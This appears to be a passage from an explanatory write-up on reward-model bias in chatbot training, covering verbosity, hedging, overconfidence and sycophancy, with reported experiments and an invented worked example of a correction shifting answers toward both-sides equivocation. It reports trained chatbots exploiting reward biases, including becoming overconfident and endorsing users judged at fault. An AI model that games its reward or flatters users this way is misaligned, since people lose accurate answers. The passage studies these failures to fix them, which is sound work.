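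Combining up to four edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%, from 32.8% to 50.8%, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on three tests in which style conflicts with quality. Liu and colleagues then trained two chatbots, once with the original RM-Mistral-7B and once with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results:

| Chatbot | Reward used in training | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
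|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | Original | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | Edited | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | Original | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | Edited | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

Qwen became much wordier when trained on the original reward, but only slightly wordier when trained on the edited one. Both runs started from the same chatbot, so this is good evidence that the reward caused most of the increase. An experiment on hedging could use the same design. It would apply only the hedging edit, then count how often the trained chatbot hedges or gives no verdict on settled and contested questions.

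### What might take the place of hedging

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the leading Skywork reward model's scores, minus a penalty for length. They ran the training four times each with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
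| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in the model's own words | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But the model also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty was the cause.

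Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. They note that a length penalty discourages hedging, since hedges take up words. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to reason. The researchers measured stated confidence, so the results don't show how many hedges disappeared.

A correction aimed at hedges could similarly increase both-sides answers. Suppose a policy answers a settled moral question with a direct verdict 60% of the time, a hedged verdict 30% of the time and a both-sides answer 10% of the time. The reward model gives the hedged verdict 0.20 points more than the direct one, and the both-sides answer 0.15 more (all these numbers are invented). With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy under the original reward and under one without the hedging bonus would be:

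| Kind of answer | Starting policy | Original reward | Hedging bonus removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 60% | 18% | 45% |
| Hedged verdict | 30% | 68% | 22% |
| Both-sides answer | 10% | 14% | 33% |

The correction cuts hedged verdicts from 68% to 22%, but it makes moral equivocation worse because the share of answers with no verdict more than doubles. Both-sides answers score the same as before, but hedged verdicts no longer displace as many of them.

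Tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed, shift the bias elsewhere or lower quality, depending on the policy that developers start from, while every score on a fixed test set stays the same. They recommend using the corrected reward to train policies or select answers, starting from at least two policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. For moral questions, the share of answers without a verdict is also worth reporting. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias, and none measured the confidence of the resulting answers.

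Pooled averages can also make a failed correction look successful. When Lamparth and colleagues tested an earlier method for removing length bias, the average correlation between reward and length across all answers fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. A correction for hedging could likewise bring the average effect to zero if it left reward models rewarding hedging on settled questions and penalizing it on contested ones, the opposite of what most developers would want.

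Shortening answers to reduce long both-sides replies could encourage siding with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight chatbots to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the chatbot and the prompt. This is only a correlation, but it comes from moral questions. If it holds during training, a length penalty might replace both-sides answers with ones that tell users they did nothing wrong.

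### Keeping the hedges that belong

On factual questions, an answer key shows which hedges are warranted. A developer who wants to remove unwarranted hedges from moral answers needs labels that say which questions are settled. With such labels, the reward model could learn from both kinds of question at once, much as Leng and colleagues taught theirs when to reward high and low confidence:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_s, \text{direct}) - r(x_s, \text{balanced})\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(x_c, \text{balanced}) - r(x_c, \text{direct})\big)$$

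Here $x_s$ is a settled question and $x_c$ is a contested one. The first term trains the reward model to score "The foreman was wrong" above a both-sides answer. The second trains it to score a both-sides answer about assisted dying above a one-sided verdict. Because both-sides answers win on contested questions and lose on settled ones, the reward model can't fit the data by favoring or penalizing them everywhere.

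Reliable labels would be expensive. Suppose a developer calls a question settled when every rater gives the same verdict. Three randomly chosen raters would all agree on 37% of the questions that divide the public 70 to 30, and ten would all agree on about 3%. More raters don't help if they all come from one country or one side of politics, since they may agree on something that many other people dispute.

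Letting users choose between tentative and confident answers would avoid some of these decisions, but not this one. A user who likes a gentle tone may want to hear "I think the foreman was wrong", but still be poorly served by an answer that never says the foreman was wrong.

Developers could also rely on a published standard, as Javed and colleagues did when they used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to decide which questions had a clear answer. But while the declaration covers slavery and fire codes cover locked exits, neither covers most of what people ask chatbots about their families, friends and coworkers. For those questions, developers would still have to choose whose agreement counts.
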